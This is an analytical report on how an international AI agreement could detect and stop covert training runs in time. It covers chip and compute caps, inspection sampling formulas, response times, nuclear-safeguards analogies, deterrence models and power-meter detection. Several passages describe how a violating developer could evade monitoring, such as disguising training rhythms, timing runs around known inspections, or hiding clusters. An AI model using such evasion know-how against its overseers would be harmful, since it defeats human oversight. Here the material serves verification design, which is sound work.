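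Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar advance would shorten the 289-day run to 40 days and the detection window to 10 days. The verifier might have little warning, and none if the violator made the discovery and kept it secret.

A developer could use the same gains to shrink its cluster instead. With threefold progress each year, a 289-day run that had needed 10,000 chips would need 3,300 after one year and 1,100 after two. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of an agreement do. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones don't depend on spotting a building, though they also become more expensive as the limits fall.

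Better hardware also shrinks the footprint. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that chip performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year, so each new generation does the same work with less power and cooling. An agreement has a better chance of keeping hardware gains from a covert developer than algorithmic ones, because few companies make advanced chips, while an algorithm can be copied freely once someone publishes or leaks it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines.

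Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as training. Above 10^22 FLOP, developers could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would treat an unfamiliar method as a sign of forbidden research. Scher admits that verifying such a ban is one of the plan's weak points. He is hopeful mainly because few people do this work. He puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at 1,000 to 2,000, though including hardware companies and other employers raises the count to about 100,000. He adds that the problem would be much harder if AI systems did most of the research.

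Governments probably can't completely stop the spread of ideas, but the table suggests that slowing it would still help a lot. Cutting yearly progress from threefold to 1.5-fold keeps the window open for more than three extra years.

### Caps on unmonitored chips

An agreement can try to guarantee a minimum duration for a covert run by limiting how many chips anyone may hold without monitoring or a licence. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes three proposals that combine such a limit with a ban on large training runs: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The last two state the chip limit as a processing speed, which the table converts to H100-equivalents. The durations assume 40% utilisation.

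| Proposal | Chips allowed without monitoring or a licence | Time to reach the size that needs approval | Time to reach the banned size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 | 18 days (10^22 FLOP) | 5 years (10^24 FLOP) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 1,000 | 289 days (10^25 FLOP) | 79 years (10^27 FLOP) |
| *A Narrow Path* | 100 | 8 years (10^25 FLOP) | about 800 years (10^27 FLOP) |

Scher and colleagues' own times, given in the first section, are shorter because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and higher utilisation.

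These durations apply only to someone who obeys the chip limit while breaking the training limit. Someone who hid 1,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, whether the cap was 16 chips or 100. The minimum length of a covert run therefore depends on the largest cluster that investigators could miss. If that cluster has 10,000 chips, a run is certain to last at least 90 days only if the forbidden capability needs at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

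A low cap is still useful, because it makes the hidden cluster itself a violation. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, every party must register all its clusters above the limit within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. After the 120 days, inspectors who find an unregistered cluster can act without showing that anyone has trained a model on it. If a developer hides a cluster for a year and then starts a 29-day run, the verifier has 394 days to find the site before the run ends, instead of 29.

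The cap would have to fall as algorithms improve. If they improved threefold each year, one H100 could do after two and a half years what 16 could do at the start. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them may be impossible and would also be wrong. They already allow for a cut from 16 chips to eight, which would double the time a small cluster needs. A much lower cap would cover many more owners, and small clusters are the hardest to find.

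### Caps on training compute

A cap on the size of training runs affects the length of a covert run indirectly, by limiting how good a model the violator can start from. Suppose that a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP and that a developer can continue training a permitted model in secret. On 10,000 chips, the remaining work would take:

- 286 days if the agreement permits models up to 10^24 FLOP
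- 145 days if it permits 5 × 10^25
- 29 days if it permits 9 × 10^25

A cap just below the dangerous level would therefore leave the verifier very little time to detect a secret run, even if every permitted model were harmless. Scher and colleagues set their cap at 10^24 FLOP partly to leave a buffer for better algorithms. That is slightly less compute than was used to train the leading open models of 2025.

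Models that already exist weaken this protection. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The draft therefore limits further training of older models to 10^23 FLOP. On 10,000 chips, a violator would pass that limit in seven hours, or in about a day at the lower utilisation typical of reinforcement learning. No verifier could respond that quickly, so enforcing the limit on older models depends on inspectors finding the chips beforehand.

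Compute caps also need regular revision. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the parties would have to cut the 10^24 limit to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year to hold capability steady. After a little over four years, the limit would reach 10^22, the level below which the draft requires no approval. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower a limit at once, but only for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to the change. Either government could block it if it benefited from a looser limit, while the detection window kept shrinking.

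### Limits chosen by time

An agreement could instead start from the warning time it needs and work back to the limits. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked this way. It was designed to keep the country at least a year from a bomb, and its limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium followed from that aim.

For AI, the parties would estimate how long a skilled and well-funded team would take to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one. Suppose they want this to take at least two years and believe that a violator could hide 10,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in two years, so turning the best permitted model into a dangerous one would have to require at least that much more compute. If the violator could hide only 1,000 chips, a tenth as much would be enough. The parties could therefore allow more capable models in exchange for tighter control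 of chips, or the reverse. They would tighten one or the other whenever a more efficient training method became public.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous capability needs. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, and use FLOP only because no one can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Estimating how many years a secret team would need requires the same prediction, plus a forecast of how fast the team would work. Better AI models also speed up AI research, so the last stage of work on a dangerous system may go faster than the earlier ones. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the parties would have to aim for three years to be sure of one year.

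A fixed cap has the same problem, because whoever sets it has to guess how far the cap is from danger. Basing the limit on warning time makes that guess explicit and gives the parties a reason to revisit it. But governments could argue indefinitely about whether a rival is two or four years from a dangerous system, whereas inspectors can count chips and operations. The most workable arrangement is probably to negotiate the warning time first, then write the rules in chips and FLOP.

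If the best existing models are already close to the dangerous level, the parties could get a long warning time only by deleting those models or giving up many of their chips. Deleting them would not help much if similar models are already public.

Some critics would go further and get rid of the chips. As long as large data centres exist, a government that abandoned the agreement could train a forbidden model within weeks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because people could no longer use existing AI systems, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. Whether they are right is hard to test, because it depends on how governments would behave in a crisis. Their draft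 does allow the parties to limit yearly chip production, so that no country can build up a large stock and then withdraw. This would keep breakout times from getting much shorter, but it would not remove the 20 million chips that already exist.

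## How fast must a verifier detect a run in order to stop it?

Suppose a verifier needs 30 days to stop a covert run and wants a 90% chance of finding it in time. It would then have to detect a 90-day run within 26 days on average, and a 54-day run, as long as DeepSeek-V3's, within about 10. A 29-day run would finish before the verifier could stop it, even if it were detected immediately, unless the response were faster. A verifier that only wants to deter cheating may need much less than a 90% chance, but how much less depends on what a government expects to gain from the model and to lose if it is exposed.

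### Confirming, deciding and acting

The response time is the time needed to confirm the finding, decide what to do and shut down the chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, cites a 1989 American assessment of the START nuclear arms treaty that similarly separated collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

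| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming: inspectors reach the site and rule out a lawful explanation | 3 days | 14 days |
| Deciding: the parties agree that there is a breach and choose a response | 3 days | 12 days |
| Acting: someone shuts down the chips and secures the checkpoints | 1 day | 4 days |
| Total | 7 days | 30 days |

All of these figures are assumptions. Nobody has yet stopped a training run under such an agreement, so there is no record to measure.

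In the fast case, the parties must agree on access rights beforehand. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, can visit some sites at short notice. According to its 2022 safeguards glossary, inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice under the additional protocol, an agreement that widens their access. If they are already on the site for another inspection, two hours is usually enough. But routine inspections require a week's notice at plants that have no plutonium and no uranium enriched above 5%. In the fast case, a week's notice would leave no time to inspect the chips.

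Even the slow case may be optimistic. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argued that a month is too short for the agency's staff to report to its Board of Governors and for the Board to report to the UN Security Council, let alone for diplomatic pressure to work. If an AI agreement sent its findings through similar bodies and they took 60 days, a 54-day run would finish before anyone could stop it, and a verifier would have to detect a 90-day run within its first 30 days.

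False alarms could also slow the confirming step. The IAEA usually sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less in its statistical tests of nuclear accounts, according to the 2001 edition of its glossary. A verifier that checked 200 data centres every month with a 5% false-alarm rate would have to investigate about ten false alarms a month. If it had too few inspectors, it could take days to get to a real finding.

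### The detection rate each run requires

Many findings depend on luck, such as a tip from an employee or a satellite passing on a clear day. The simplest way to model them is to assume that they arrive at random, at an average rate of m per day. The chance of at least one finding within a window of w days is then

**1 − e^(−mw)**

and the average wait for the first finding is 1/m days. For a 90% chance, e^(−mw) has to equal 0.1, so mw has to equal ln 10, or 2.30. The average wait can therefore be at most w/2.30. With a 30-day response, a 90-day run has a window of 60 days, and 60/2.30 is 26 days.

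| Length of run | Window, 30-day response | Longest average wait | Window, 7-day response | Longest average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 150 days | 65 days | 173 days | 75 days |
| 90 days | 60 days | 26 days | 83 days | 36 days |
| 54 days | 24 days | 10 days | 47 days | 20 days |
| 29 days | none | cannot be stopped | 22 days | 10 days |

A faster response makes little difference for the longest run, but it doubles the time available to detect the 54-day run and makes it possible to stop the 29-day run. A verifier that expects short runs may gain more from settling in advance who can order a shutdown than from buying better sensors.

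If detection takes 26 days on average, the verifier would find half of all 90-day runs within 18 days but would still have missed one in ten by day 60. A 99% chance of detection by day 60 would require an average of 13 days, while an even chance would allow 87. The 90% target matches the "high" detection probability in the 2001 glossary. The glossary's "low" level is 20%, which would allow an average of 269 days for the same run.

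Several methods can achieve the required rate together. If they work independently, their rates add up, so three methods that would each take 78 days on average to detect a run would take 26 days together. But methods are seldom fully independent, because a remote and well-guarded site may escape several of them at once. The formula also assumes that every run would eventually be detected. If one hidden site in five is invisible to every available method, the chance of detection can't exceed 80%, however long the run lasts.

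A verifier has more time if the hidden cluster is itself a violation, because it can act before the run starts. In the previous section's example, a developer hid a cluster for a year before a 29-day run. If the response takes 30 days, the verifier has 364 days to find the site and still stop the run. A verifier that takes 158 days on average to find such a site has a 90% chance of finding it in time.

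The deadline can also fall before the run ends. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls detection early only if it comes before a country has gained any meaningful advantage from its violation. If the unfinished model in the 90-day run would already be valuable on day 70, the chips have to stop by then, which shortens the window to 40 days and the permissible average wait to 17 days.

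### Checks at fixed intervals

A verifier could also check at regular intervals, for example by examining every declared data centre. If each check is certain to reveal a run, the interval can be as long as the detection window. Checks every 60 days would then always catch a 90-day run with at least 30 days left to respond.

Random visits are less efficient. If they average one every 60 days, some gaps are much longer than others, and the chance of a visit within any given 60 days is only 63%. Raising that chance to 90% requires a visit every 26 days on average, or 2.3 times as many visits.

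However, a fixed schedule can fail completely if the interval is slightly too long. If the checks came every 70 days, a developer who didn't know the dates would still face an 86% chance of being detected in time. But a developer who knew them could start just after a check, so that the next one found the run on day 70. The response would then end on day 100, ten days after the training finished.

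A developer that knows the inspection dates can also make sure it appears compliant when inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem, and the IAEA lists borrowing material from another facility during an inspection as a concealment method. Fixed dates therefore work best when inspectors can examine tamper-proof records of the whole period since their last visit. Otherwise some visits have to be unannounced, as the IAEA's rules allow for a portion of its routine inspections.

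Few checks are certain to succeed, and imperfect ones have to be more frequent. If each check has a 50% chance of finding the run, four checks give a 94% chance overall, so the verifier needs one every 15 days in a 60-day window. If each has a 20% chance, the verifier needs 11 checks, or about one every five days. The average time to find the run is then close to the 26 days required when findings come at random, so regular timing has lost most of its advantage.

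### How many chips must inspectors sample?

Shavit calculated how many checks his snapshot design, described in the first section, would need for chips that the verifier knows about. Inspectors check each sampled chip's serial number to confirm that it is the one they requested, then read its log of weight snapshots and look for signs of tampering. The owner can send the chips to a neutral site to avoid letting inspectors into the data centre.

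The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

**s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ / T)**

The terms are:

- **s**, the number of chips inspected in each monitoring period
- **p**, the desired chance of catching the run
- **H**, the size of run that the rule concerns, in FLOP
- **a**, the number of operations a chip performs in a day at full speed
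- **T**, the length of the run in days
- **C**, the number of chips the owner has
- **f**, the average number of snapshots a chip saves in a day
- **Tₘ**, the length of the monitoring period in days, which is also the longest acceptable delay after the run ends

A run of H operations over T days needs at least H/(a × T) chips, and dividing that number by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot during the monitoring period is 1 − e^(−f × Tₘ). Multiplying these two chances gives the chance that a single inspection exposes the run. The formula's ratio of logarithms is the number of inspections needed to reduce the chance of missing the run every time to 1 − p. The final factor, Tₘ/T, spreads those inspections over the monitoring periods that the run spans.

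Shavit's table of examples includes a hypothetical model called Chinchilla-280B, which takes 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The owner has 100,000 H100s, each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, the monitoring period is 30 days and the target is 90%. His result corresponds to a run that lasts a year:

1. The run takes about 115,000 chip-days at full speed, so 314 chips could complete it in a year.
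2. A randomly chosen chip has a 0.314% chance of being one of them.
3. Over 30 days, a participating chip has a 95% chance of saving a snapshot, so each inspection has a 0.298% chance of exposing the run.
4. log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.00298) = 771 inspections over the year.
5. That is about 63 inspections every 30 days.

Inspectors check seven chips a year for an owner of 1,000 chips and about 77,000 a year for an owner of 10 million, a little under 1% of the chips in each case.

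These numbers are cautious because they assume the chips run at full speed. At 40% utilisation, the run would need two and a half times as many chips, and about 310 inspections a year would be enough. But under a rule against runs above H, a snapshot is incriminating only if it is taken after the run has passed H, so inspectors would hardly ever catch a run that only just exceeded H. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice H, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in this example. To catch runs of 10^25 FLOP with the same confidence, the verifier would have to halve H, which takes about 1,540 inspections a year.

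The 30 days start when the run ends, so the developer may already have the model when inspectors expose the violation.

### Why stretching the run barely helps

Using fewer chips for longer barely changes a violator's chance of avoiding the sample. If the violator uses half as many chips, each inspection is half as likely to pick one of them, but the run lasts twice as long, so inspectors carry out twice as many inspections before it ends.

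A violator that spreads a run over more time and fewer chips delays its model but barely lowers its chance of being caught. For example, it could complete the Chinchilla-280B run in 30 days on about 3,800 chips, and 62 inspections would give a 90% chance of catching it. If it stretched the run to a year on 314 chips and inspections continued at the same monthly rate, that chance would fall by less than half a percentage point. Shavit finds that even a hundredfold stretch lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%.

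He also proves that using more chips for a shorter time can't reduce the chance of detection. Each chip is then less likely to have saved a snapshot, but there are more chips that inspectors could find. However, the proof assumes that inspections happen after training ends. If the aim is to stop the run, shortening it does help the violator, because inspectors have fewer days to look.

### Sampling early enough to stop a run

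Shavit's method for detecting a run earlier is to lower the threshold and sample continuously. Combining this method with the timing condition gives the number of inspections needed to stop a run. Suppose the forbidden run is 10^25 FLOP, the owner again has 100,000 H100s working at full speed, and snapshots become incriminating at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the way through.

A 90-day run passes that mark on day 9. With a 30-day response, the detection window closes on day 60, which leaves 51 days for the search. The run occupies about 1,290 chips, or 1.3% of the total. Averaged over the 51 days, a participating chip has an 80% chance of already holding an incriminating snapshot, so each inspection has about a 1% chance of success. Inspectors need about 220 inspections in that time to reach 90%, or 1,600 a year. The same calculation for other runs gives:

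| Length of run | Inspections a year, 30-day response | Inspections a year, 7-day response |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 1,100 | 900 |
| 90 days | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| 54 days | 3,800 | 1,200 |
| 29 days | cannot be stopped | 2,000 |

For long runs, a verifier needs only slightly more sampling to stop the training than to prove afterwards that it happened. The number of inspections needed rises steeply when the response takes up much of the run. Stopping a 54-day run takes three times as many inspections with a 30-day response as with a 7-day one.

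Short runs are hard to catch partly because the wait for a snapshot averages ten days. If chips saved one every day, the number of inspections needed would fall from 3,800 to about 2,200. But saving a snapshot briefly freezes the chip, and all the other chips in a training run may have to wait for it because they work in step.

Verification would not require a very large number of inspectors. Shavit expects that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially at a central site. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 200 times the stock in this example. If all of them were as fast as an H100 and the verifier treated the world's chips as a single stock, catching a 90-day run in time for a 30-day response would take about 320,000 inspections a year, or 320 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021, according to Shavit.

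These numbers assume that every chip logs its activity and that the verifier knows where every chip is. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and it may be impossible to add them. Shavit also expects that some chips would have to be exempt from logging until inspectors can reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. A random sample drawn from a register also misses any chip that isn't on it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden facilities decides whether verification succeeds. For a run in an unregistered cluster, the verifier has to rely on the searches and tips in the random model.

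### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The IAEA has faced a similar timing problem for decades. Its inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. They start from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount someone could make a bomb from, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. They then estimate the conversion time, or how long a country would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon. The conversion times below are from the agency's 2022 glossary, and the detection goals are from the 2001 edition.

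| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same in chemical compounds or unused mixed fuel | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals determine how often inspectors visit. They can be longer if the agency has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear material. The section on safeguards concepts in the 2022 edition no longer lists fixed goals. It defines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step toward a weapon, and the agency uses that estimate to plan inspections for each country.

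An AI agreement could borrow the basic method of estimating how long the forbidden step takes and setting the frequency of checks accordingly. The agency's conversion times pessimistically assume that the country has already built every plant it needs, tested the process and made the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. An AI agreement could likewise assume that the developer has already installed its chips, prepared its data and finished its experiments, so that only the training run remains.

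The grading of nuclear safeguards by material also applies to AI. A developer with a strong existing model is closer to a forbidden one than a developer starting from scratch, just as a country with plutonium metal is closer to a bomb than one with only natural uranium. A verifier might therefore check every week or two at sites where developers keep powerful models, and less often at other sites.

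Cochran's criticism of the nuclear goals would also apply to an AI agreement that copied them too closely. The one-month goal for metal is three to four times the conversion time of 7–10 days, so a country could make the parts of a bomb well before inspectors were due to notice. He considers that conversion time realistic because, by his reckoning, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. The longer goals roughly match the upper end of the conversion times, which leaves no time for a response. They aim for a detection delay D no longer than T, but stopping the violator requires D + R to be less than T. Cochran adds that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept actual inspections less frequent than the goals required.

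The analogy is limited because training times are less stable than conversion times. Conversion times depend mostly on chemistry and metalworking, and the agency's estimates in 2022 were the same as those Cochran discussed in 2005. The length of a training run depends on how many chips the violator uses, and better algorithms can shorten it within a year. Detection goals under an AI agreement would therefore have to be recalculated regularly and based on the largest cluster a violator could plausibly use.

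The nuclear goals also apply to material that the country has declared, so inspectors know how much there should be and can notice if some is missing. The agency has no comparable deadline for finding secret facilities. According to *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, the agency's presentations suggest that targets for these would specify how often analysts carry out particular studies and, where possible, how often inspectors visit, not how soon they must find something. A verifier looking for hidden data centres may have to accept similar targets, such as examining all suitable satellite images every month, because it can't promise to find every site within 26 days.

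### How much detection does deterrence require?

A government that expects exposure may not start a covert run. The IAEA counts deterrence among the aims of its inspections but describes it in its glossary as "essentially non-quantifiable". Gan quantifies deterrence by assuming how much a government values each outcome.

In his model, two rival countries pause the development of more capable AI. One leads by six months, and either could secretly resume. If the other finds out in time, it resumes too, and the two are back in a race. His example gives each country these payoffs, before the cost of monitoring:

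- 3.2 for a secret advance that the rival never answers
- 2.5 if both keep to the pause
- 1.0 for an open race
- 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances

A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if its rival catches it. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, falls to the 2.5 it would get by complying. The chance of detection therefore has to be at least

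**(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 0.7 / 2.2 = 32%**

The rival has 12 months to respond, so a 32% chance corresponds to an average wait of about 31 months. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Monitoring good enough to deter a calculating government may therefore be a poor defence against one that misjudges the odds or wants the model whatever the risk.

In this example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, which is far longer than a typical training run. The rival also responds by restarting its own programme, and nobody shuts down the violator's chips. The 32% result therefore doesn't apply to stopping a single run. If detection took 31 months on average, a verifier would have only a 6% chance of finding a 90-day run within its 60-day window.

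Gan acknowledges that the values he assigns to survival and strategic control, which determine the payoffs, are not based on evidence. The required chance of detection depends heavily on these values. It would rise from 32% to 83% if an unanswered breakout were worth 10 instead of 3.2, perhaps because the government expected a decisive military advantage.

Better monitoring also costs more money, and each country will pay for it only if the agreement still leaves that country better off than a race would. At the costs Gan assumes, the best monitoring that both countries would pay for gives a 49% chance of detection within 12 months. A 90% chance would be too expensive, even though both countries would benefit from the pause.

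### A window that shrinks during a pause

Gan describes how growing stocks of chips can shorten the detection window, much as better algorithms did in the previous section. He assumes that both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, doubling it every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a country that cheats later in the pause has more chips and can close the gap in less time.

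| Months since the pause began | Time for the follower to catch up | Longest average wait that still deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

Monitoring has to become faster to keep up, and eventually it costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries paying for it. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, but if the cost doubles, the agreement can't work even at the start. A slow response also lowers the limit, to 14.8 months if a country needs one month to restart its programme after a finding, and to 10.9 months if it needs two.

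The limit would come sooner between more equal rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Faster growth in computing power would also bring the limit forward. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the limit in the main example would fall from 18.9 months to 10.9. An agreement that also limited chip production would slow this growth, which should extend the limit.

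Deterrence also requires a threat that the other side believes. Gan assumes that a country would rather race than wait while its rival advances. But in the scenario on which he bases his model, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. With risks that high, the leading country would do better to keep waiting, so its rival would not believe its threat to restart, and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating in the first six months of the pause. Shutting down the violator's chips avoids this problem because the other country can respond without joining a dangerous race.

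## Which monitoring methods are fast enough?

At a known data centre, a power meter could reveal ordinary training within minutes, and inspectors stationed on site could probably find it within days. Either method would be early enough to stop a 30-day run if the response takes a week. At an undeclared site, the verifier has to find the building first, and nobody has measured how long that takes for data centres. Secret nuclear facilities have stayed hidden for periods ranging from about 18 months to nine years. A verifier therefore can't count on finding a hidden cluster during a run of one to three months. Its best chance is to find the chips or the site before training starts.

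### How a power meter detects training

The chips in a pretraining run alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. Calculating takes 55% to 80% of each cycle, and their power draw falls by about 30% during the exchange. All the chips do this in step, so the building's power draw rises and falls at the same pace. Chips that answer users' questions handle a constantly changing mix of requests, and their power draw usually has no steady rhythm.

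In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues published a way to find this rhythm with a meter on the site's power supply, outside the operator's control:

1. The meter records the power draw at least twice a second for five minutes.
2. A program cuts the recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds. For each piece, it measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
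3. The program looks for a strong frequency that continues from piece to piece. The pace of a real run drifts, so the program lets the frequency change but deducts points for each change.
4. If the best path scores above a threshold, the program reports training.

The score is

**(sum of contrasts along the path − penalties for changes in frequency) / number of pieces**

The contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the strength at the chosen frequency to the median strength in that piece. The threshold is about 0.91, which 1% of recordings without a large training run exceed by chance. In one example where the chips were only serving users, the best path scored 0.73.

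The team tested the method on simulated data centres. One large job took 90% of the computing power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The program had to classify the large job as training or serving users. It detected every training run whose pace was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% of those that drifted most. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

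The meter has to be fairly quick, because the detection rate fell to about a third when it averaged the power over a full second. Ordinary billing meters, which typically record a total every 15 minutes or hour, would be useless for this.

### From five minutes to a day

A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day at every site. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence from many periods. They first work out p, the share of training-free periods that score at least as high as the one observed. Each period then multiplies the evidence by

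**1 / (2√p)**

and the program raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A period with p = 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 5, and one with p = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.7. Five periods in a row at p = 0.01 are enough for an alarm, after 25 minutes. The team compared each period with 5,000 training-free ones, which limits the multiplier to about 35, so the earliest possible alarm comes after two periods, or ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the program raised three false alarms.

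The team also simulated operators who know the method and try to disguise their training. In the hardest cases, the program detected 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It would have missed nearly all the others however long the test continued. But in small-scale training, the disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same performance. At that rate, a 54-day run would take 104 days on the same chips, which would give other methods more time to find it.

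Once a site has a working meter, speeding up the response would help more than improving the meter, because even a day's delay is short compared with the response time.

### What power metering can miss or mistake

All these results come from simulated power data. The simulation of training uses published measurements, but its designers could check it only roughly, because companies keep the power records of whole data centres private. Kimpson and colleagues built the simulation of serving users themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. Testing one chip would reveal little, because the drop in power comes from many chips pausing together. On a single A100 drawing about 370 watts, the rhythm changed the power draw by only a few watts.

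In an experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp that the paper cites, a probe clamped around a chip's power cable distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. But few agreements would give a verifier that kind of access to individual chips.

Other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm, for example when a company processes a large batch of requests in step. The chips' own power management can set it off too, and it caused a slow oscillation in measurements on an A100. The team suggests keeping a list of known rhythms for each site, as physicists do when they search for gravitational waves.

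If a verifier restarted the day-long test every morning at 200 data centres, it would expect about six random false alarms a month. A site with a persistent rhythm could set off the alarm every day until inspectors explained the rhythm.

The method also works only for training in which the chips synchronize at roughly the expected rate. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because most of its chips generate text much as they would for users. If an agreement allows small training runs, the meter will detect those too, but it can't show which runs exceed the limit. It is therefore most useful at sites where all training is banned.

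### Why total energy says little about total computation

A verifier could try to measure the size of a run by adding up the energy a site uses. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a total could rule out. The difficulty is that the same operation can take more or less energy, depending on the data, the number format and how the chip is running. The verifier has to accept any total that honest work could explain, and the slack could cover hidden work:

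**hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead energy) / lowest energy per hidden operation**

The overhead covers cooling and idle equipment. The range is the highest plausible value minus the lowest. Free time on the chips sets a second limit, and the lower of the two applies.

Kimpson and colleagues found from measurements on A100s that, in the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the site's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is calculated for the declared number format, and chips run some other formats faster. This case combines extremes that may never occur together, but the team showed that hidden work of at least 41% was achievable. Under the most favourable conditions, in which the verifier can also re-run the declared work, the amount that could not be ruled out fell to 5.9%.

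If the 5.9% figure also held for a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, the hidden work could equal that of 590 H100s at full speed, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 20 days. Energy totals therefore can't show that a site of this size has stayed below the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

### Chip logs and network monitoring

Logs kept by the chips can show much more precisely what ran. In Shavit's design, enough inspections could catch even a 29-day run in time for a response that takes a week.

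The harder problem is trusting the chips. Baker and colleagues say that logs offer the fullest view of a chip's work but need security features that the owner can't defeat. They add that researchers with small budgets have broken such features on leading companies' products, and they estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, dated November 2024, suggests fitting a secure processor beside each existing chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. It estimates that a simple version would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Two years later, Kimpson and colleagues write that the tamper-resistant hardware and software needed to trust a chip's own readings do not yet exist.

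Logs also don't show whether the owner has described a run truthfully. An inspector could check by re-running parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that this method is one to five years away.

Network taps are separate devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips or servers. In principle they could reveal a run within minutes or days, but no study has measured the delay. Baker and colleagues say that simple versions could be installed in existing data centres, while the strongest would require redesigned equipment around the chips. The taps would be useless on encrypted traffic unless the verifier had the key.

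Restricting a network's speed may be easier than inspecting its traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. The outside connections could carry text answers to users but not the data that chips exchange in large-scale training. Inspectors and cameras could check the arrangement without seeing any code, and it could be ready within a year, according to the paper.

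Restricting the bandwidth between groups of chips would greatly lengthen a forbidden run. A group of 128 H100s at 40% utilisation would need 226 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than six years to reach 10^25. But it could reach 10^23 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for further training of older models, in about 23 days. The restriction could also interfere with services that handle images or video, and it would be much less useful if developers learned to train well over slow connections.

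*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that rules on computing in data centres cannot be verified today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. It assumes that governments will use the same chips for military and intelligence work they want to keep secret, which rules out some of the simplest checks.

### Inspectors on site

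Inspectors can make up for missing technology if governments give them enough access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that inspectors could start counting chips and checking their serial numbers within a year of a decision to do so. Joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves a site would take up to two years to set up.

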